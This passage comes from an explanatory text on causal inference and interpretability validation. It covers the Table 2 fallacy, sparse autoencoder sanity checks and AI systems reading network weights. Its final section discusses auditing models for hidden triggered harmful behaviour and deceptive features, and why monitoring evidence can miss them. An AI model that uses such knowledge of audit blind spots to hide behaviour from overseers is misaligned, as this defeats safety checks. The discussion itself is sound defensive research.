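Even if the assumptions are right, they usually justify a causal reading of only one coefficient in a model. Medical papers often list all the coefficients together in their second table, so Westreich and Greenland (2013) called the mistake of reading them all in the same way the "Table 2 fallacy".

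Their example is a model that predicts strokes from HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking and that both affect the risk of infection. The coefficient for HIV then gives the total effect of infection, because the model adjusts for the two things that influence both infection and stroke. But the coefficient for smoking excludes any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely, since the model holds infection constant. The coefficient for age excludes its effects through smoking and through infection.

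Now suppose stress also leads people to smoke and causes strokes, but nobody recorded people's stress. The coefficient for HIV remains correct, but the coefficient for smoking includes some of the effect of stress. The coefficient for age becomes biased too. If smoking is rarer among older people, an older smoker is more likely than a younger one to be under stress, so smokers of different ages also differ in their levels of stress.

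The juice chain could make this mistake with advertising leaflets. Suppose a leaflet brings 100 more visitors to a shop each week, who buy 10 bottles between them, and also reminds regular customers to buy 5 more. Its total effect is 15 bottles a week. In a model that includes the number of visitors, the coefficient for leaflets is only 5, so the chain might stop printing them.

DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial on causal diagrams, concludes that researchers can usually read at most one coefficient per model as a total effect, and that they cannot determine which one from the data alone. *Epidemiology of exposure to mixtures* (2020) describes two causal diagrams for the effects of two exposures on health. Adjusting for both exposures removes the bias under one diagram and can increase it under the other, yet the regression results may be identical. *A Unified Graphical Criterion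 for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) uses the diagram to give a condition under which a coefficient equals the effect that does not pass through the model's other variables.

The same limit applies to hybrid models with several named parameters. The diagram that supports a causal reading of Q10 does not automatically support a causal reading of how the base rate responds to dry air.

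### Variables that AI generates

Researchers increasingly use AI to turn clinical notes, conversations or data from wearable devices into variables, such as a fatigue score, and then adjust for them. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, propose an audit for this practice. Before looking at the outcomes, researchers fix the estimand. For each generated variable, they then record which version of the system produced it, what period its source data cover, and what role it plays. When estimating a total effect, they must not adjust for a variable derived from data recorded after the treatment. If the timing is unclear, they treat the variable as post-treatment.

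Fujita and Hattori used a simulation to test the consequences of breaking such rules, with invented numbers in place of an AI system's output. In each of 1,000 repetitions, 140 patients attended six sessions, and their condition and a scheduling variable influenced whether they received the treatment. The true average effect was 1.068.

| Adjustment | Average estimate | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
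|---|---|---|
| None | 1.852 | 0.1% |
| A more precise measure of the patient's condition, in place of the scheduling variable | 1.209 | 65.5% |
| A variable through which the treatment works | 0.667 | 0.9% |
| A noisy copy of that variable | 0.842 | 35.8% |
| The scheduling variable and the more precise measure | 1.057 | 94.7% |

The estimate of 0.667 is even lower than the definition of the effect would suggest. In the simulation's equations, only 0.25 of the effect passes through the variable, but adjusting for it removed 0.40. The extra 0.15 probably comes from the patients' true condition, which also influences that variable and which the analysis measured only roughly.

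The second row of the table shows that a better measurement can make an analysis worse if it replaces information about who received the treatment. Among patients with the same generated score, the error in the average outcome of the treated patients is

Cov(m, π) / average of π

where π is a patient's chance of treatment and m the outcome expected with treatment. Suppose two clinics have equally many patients with the same fatigue score, and the treatment does nothing. Patients at the first clinic have an average outcome of 4, and 80% of them receive the treatment. At the second clinic, the average is 2 and 20% receive it. The covariance is 0.3 and the average of π is 0.5, so the treated patients average 0.6 more than the true value of 3. The untreated ones average 0.6 less, and a useless treatment seems to add 1.2. Fujita and Hattori prove that no measure of predictive accuracy alone can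 certify a generated score as a safe replacement.

A learned parameter becomes a generated variable when researchers use it in a second analysis. Suppose the chain trains s on a full year of sales, then uses s to adjust for differences between shops when measuring the effect of a June campaign. The values of s reflect sales after June, so the adjustment can remove part of the campaign's effect.

Fujita and Hattori also show that a variable can identify where a treatment works without being the reason it works. Even if the chain's experiments prove that South Street's customers respond twice as strongly to price cuts as North Street's, the number of nearby rivals may only mark neighborhoods where people have less money. In that case, closing a rival supermarket would not change customers' price sensitivity.

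Even with the audit, an estimate can be wrong if researchers assign a wrong role. The simulation shows that the resulting error can be large, but not how often researchers make this mistake.

### Wording that fits the evidence

*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) recommends simple changes in wording. If an exploratory study finds better blood sugar control among patients who follow their treatment, researchers should write that adherence "was associated with" better control in the adjusted model. Calling adherence a "protective factor" invites readers to assume a causal effect.

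Joshi and colleagues estimated how often papers about the internals of AI models use wording that goes beyond their evidence. A language model classified 185 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking, and 53.5% of the claims could suggest stronger evidence than the method provided. When seven language models rated the same claims with identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so the estimate depends heavily on which model classifies the claims.

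The researchers say the result does not make the findings untrustworthy, because authors often write that a network "encodes" something when they only mean that a classifier can detect it. In the researchers' own materials, the classification instructions place "encodes" at the highest level, while the checklist for authors lists it as a claim of association. This inconsistency is a good reason to avoid the word in precise claims.

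The table shows suitable wording for South Street, assuming that the chain has varied its prices and that the repaired formula gives s = 2. A 10% price cut then multiplies sales by 0.9^(−2), an increase of about 23%.

| What the chain has done | What it can write |
|---|---|
| Changed s in the trained formula | "Lowering s from 2 to 1 halves the predicted percentage response to a small price change." |
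| Fitted the formula to past sales | "After adjustment for date and weather, sales were about 23% higher when the price was 10% lower." |
| Also defended a causal diagram | "If our records include everything that affected both price and sales, a 10% price cut would raise sales by about 23%." |
| Set the price at random each week | "In our test, cutting the price by 10% for a week raised average sales by about 23%." |
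| Also justified assumptions about what would have stayed the same in a particular week | "Under these assumptions, South Street would have sold about 123 bottles last week instead of 100." |

The wording for the experiment includes "for a week" because the chain tested only price cuts of that length. In Iyer's generated data, a temporary cut had five times the effect of a lasting one, so a chain that wants to lower its prices permanently would have to test that separately.

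## The same tests applied to language models

The juice chain's analysts called s a price sensitivity before training began, and the formula fixed what s could do. Nobody assigns meanings to a language model's weights in advance, so researchers extract something from the trained model, such as a direction in its activations, look at when it is active, and then name it. This adds a source of error, because the name is fitted to examples and can be wrong even if the extracted object is real. Researchers can still plant known answers, rerun the analysis on random networks, and compare results across seeds.

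### Directions, features and parameter components

A direction turns a layer's activations for a token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score, which might measure how positive the text is. A probe learns such a direction from labeled sentences, so it can find only concepts that someone has thought of.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that searches for directions without labels. It takes a layer's activations h and computes

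z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ resemble h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. There are usually many more features than activations because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This works if only a few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the hypothesis.

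Researchers name a feature by showing a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and asking for a short label. A language model then uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on other texts. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

*Parameter components* are pieces of a model's weights rather than its activations. They add up to the original weights, so they describe the calculation the model performs.

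### Four concepts with known labels

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested probes and sparse autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. A grammar generated the models' input, 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area.

Simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from the sparse autoencoders' features, and most features tracked only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally kept improving until it used about ten of them. Individual features also matched the concepts much less closely than probes did, except when two concepts were almost inseparable in the training sentences.

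The researchers then tested what the features do. For each value of a concept, such as "positive", they took the feature that correlated with it most, set it to five times its highest normal activation and measured the change in the model's final layer. They calculated

selectivity = size of the intended change / total size of the changes in other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the language model and the type of autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. These changes are spread over seven to nine values of the other concepts, so each value changes about half as much as the target on average.

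Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other, but each one affected several concepts. This may be because the features that detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does. The experiment covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, but the concepts are unlikely to be easier to separate in real text.

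### Three thousand planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a recovery test with many more features. They made each data point, a list of 100 numbers, by summing about 20 directions chosen from 3,200 planted features, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They counted a planted feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

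When all the planted features were equally common, three of four standard designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, with some features far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

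As with the river models, a good fit did not show that the contents were right. TopK's success in the easy case shows that recovery is possible, but no one could tell from the explained variance alone which design had succeeded.

### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the null control for features on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder.

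In many settings, the interpretability scores were close to those for the trained model, especially with larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, where the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time it appeared. As with the probe on the untrained BERT, much of the information is already in the words, so a feature can stand for a single word and be easy to label accurately.

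The variety of tokens that features responded to did differ between the trained and random networks. In the trained models, it grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a label fits a feature, but not that the model learned the feature in training.

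Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, training could move each direction only slightly from its random starting point, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the two. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. Across the standard tests, the restricted autoencoders and the fully trained ones scored 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts, respectively.

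These directions are not really random, though, because one that moves as far as the limit allows can reach a similarity of 0.6 with something perpendicular to its starting point. With the directions fixed completely, the explained variance fell to 58%, so learning them does help. But the usual scores barely change when that learning stops early. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

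The scores can also be too noisy to choose between methods. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar autoencoders with three seeds each. On several common measures, a different autoencoder scored best with each seed. Scores on two measures got worse as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. The most reliable measure used 113 data sets, whereas an older version of the same test used five.

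Some methods pass the random-network control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's original dimensions for features without training an autoencoder. With random weights, none of 175 candidates reached the required score in two models, and 11 did in a third. This contrast is much clearer than the one Heap and colleagues found. However, the control used only one random copy of each model, while the test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires at least 20.

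### Features that return with another seed

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature returned in about 75% of the other runs, but many features returned in nearly all of them, and a smaller group returned in almost none.

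The stable features, meaning those that returned, carried most of the information the model needs for its predictions. Removing them harmed the predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. Labels for the unstable features tended to describe spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

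Unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, so they are not just noise. For example, suppose one run finds three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction from one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction from the other, so all six would count as unstable. A researcher could report the space, but could not report either run's three directions as three separate concepts.

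The 96 autoencoders were all applied to the same trained GPT-2, so their agreement on a feature shows only that the feature does not depend on an autoencoder's random start. Another GPT-2 trained from scratch might not have the feature, and the feature's label could still be wrong.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

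W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the activations point along one direction, V_c, and adds that amount of another direction, U_c, to the output. A small correction term makes the sum exact.

Different sets of pieces can add up to the same original. For instance, a matrix that leaves two numbers unchanged can be split into one piece for each number, or into one piece for their sum and another for their difference. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a requirement about removing pieces (ablation). For every token, a helper network estimates which pieces matter. Training keeps the number of these pieces small while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed. It tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

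The stricter test removes the supposedly unimportant pieces in different combinations because removing them all at once can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so the stricter test marks both as important. It still can't always determine which piece is important. In the model with two redundant pathways described earlier, either pathway can pass as the important one, because removing the other doesn't change the output.

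Bushnaq and colleagues report that methods of this kind can identify known mechanisms in toy models, even when the mechanisms do not line up with individual neurons. For a real language model, there is no list of true mechanisms to check against. The researchers tested their method on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and processing an average token required 205 of them. When the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas a competing method split its features further as its capacity grew.

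With all the pieces but without the correction term, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant pieces were not always safe to remove. A short search for damaging combinations found some that changed the model's predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long found some that changed them completely. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition need not survive every such search, since an extreme search can exploit harmless noise, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

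One example shows why the choice of test matters. The model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". In the original model, removing the pieces that one layer uses to pass on information from earlier tokens cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In a reduced version with only the important pieces, the same removal left the probability at about 1. A researcher who tested only the reduced version would have concluded that this layer was unnecessary.

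The pieces also differed considerably between seeds. On average, a piece's best match in another run had a similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct one. If so, under Kostanian and Beklaryan's uniqueness requirement, no single piece could be called "the" mechanism for a behavior.

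The best evidence for a label comes from a small edit. One piece was active at the start of emoticons, such as on the colon in a smiley. Bushnaq and colleagues predicted from this label that changing the piece's output direction would make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, and it did. They say they picked an easy case, and a conventional method trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than their edit.

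### Which claims the evidence supports

Shi and colleagues grade such methods on a six-level scale, from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. A successful probe belongs near the bottom. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure how the model's behavior changes, much as causal claims about prices require an intervention. The table applies this idea to the results above.

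| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts sentiment | The activations contain information about sentiment | The model uses this information |
| A feature's label predicts when it is active | The label fits the texts that activate the feature | The model learned the feature in training |
| Features return across seeds, and removing them hurts predictions | As a group, they carry information the model uses | Each one is a separate concept with the right name |
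| Changing a feature changes sentiment | The feature influences sentiment | It influences nothing else |
| Removing or editing a piece of the weights has the expected effect | The piece contributes to this behavior as described | The whole computation is understood |

None of these methods has reached the top of the scale for a whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues graph how strongly the pieces of the model they identify influence one another on a given prompt, but point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

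### AI systems that read weights

In late 2026, researchers began testing whether AI systems can skip these methods and read a network's weights directly. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks involving small networks. The model could write programs and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train one.

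Astra solved all 40 reading problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, and all 20 in which the answer also depended on a statistical model stated in the task. It solved 65 of the 126 problems in which the answer depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen.

One technique recovers statistics of the training data from values that many networks store. Suppose three units compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the network stores their variances as 1, 4 and 7. The variance of the sum is 1 + 4 + 2 × the covariance, so the covariance is 1 and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.5. Anyone can check this calculation without guessing what x₁ and x₂ mean.

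Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text and asked what they meant. The model had no tools and was not given the class names. Its arithmetic was often good. From stored statistics, it inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it identified the data set and found that the outputs fell into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals.

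Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups, but every class name it gave for them was wrong because it had assumed the standard order. As a null control, he scrambled the weights. Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%. It also described a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and called one output "frog" because of a feature that in fact responded most to trees.

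Although the two studies tested different AI systems under different conditions, and most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, their results are consistent. AI systems can reliably calculate what the weights determine, but when the weights do not determine a meaning, the systems may supply one from familiar examples. The limits of what they can do reliably are changing quickly. On 30 of the hardest problems, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than its predecessor.

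Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, used a more demanding test of an interpretation. Claude described a small network in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt the network from that description and the task. For 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, every rebuilt network was fully accurate. By itself, this accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions were right, because an AI system can write a sorting program without one. The control is more useful. Networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 1.7 times for networks built from descriptions.

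The descriptions therefore contained information about how the originals worked. However, these networks were written by hand by AI agents who had been told to keep them understandable. A network that learned its weights from data may have no accurate 200-word description.

### Using these readings in safety audits

Safety auditors want to know whether a model has behavior that ordinary tests miss, such as a harmful response that appears only after a rare phrase. Examining the model's internals could help because the auditors would not have to guess the phrase. But failing to find a feature for such a trigger is weak evidence that the model is safe. The autoencoders Korznikov and colleagues trained found mostly common features, so they would be likely to miss a rare trigger.

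A suspicious feature is weak evidence of a hidden behavior if the auditing method flags clean models nearly as often as altered ones. Auditors can measure both rates by planting a hidden behavior in ten copies of a model, leaving ten others clean, and applying their method without knowing which is which. Suppose it flags eight of the altered copies and seven of the clean ones. If the auditors thought beforehand that a new model had a 10% chance of containing the behavior, a flag would raise this to only 11%. If the method flagged eight altered copies and one clean one, a flag would raise it to 47%. These figures apply to a real hidden behavior only if the planted one is about as rare and as hard to find.

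The same caution applies when the auditor is an AI system. Others can check its calculations against the weights, but they need to run the model to test its claims about what the weights mean. In Ahmed's example, running the model on a few pictures of frogs and trees would have exposed the wrong label. Auditors can also rename or reorder the outputs and see whether the interpretation changes to match.

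Anyone who switches off a feature labeled "deception" should measure what else changes, since the features in Mueller and colleagues' experiment usually affected several concepts. They also need to test whether the model still behaves deceptively, because a redundant pathway may produce the same behavior.
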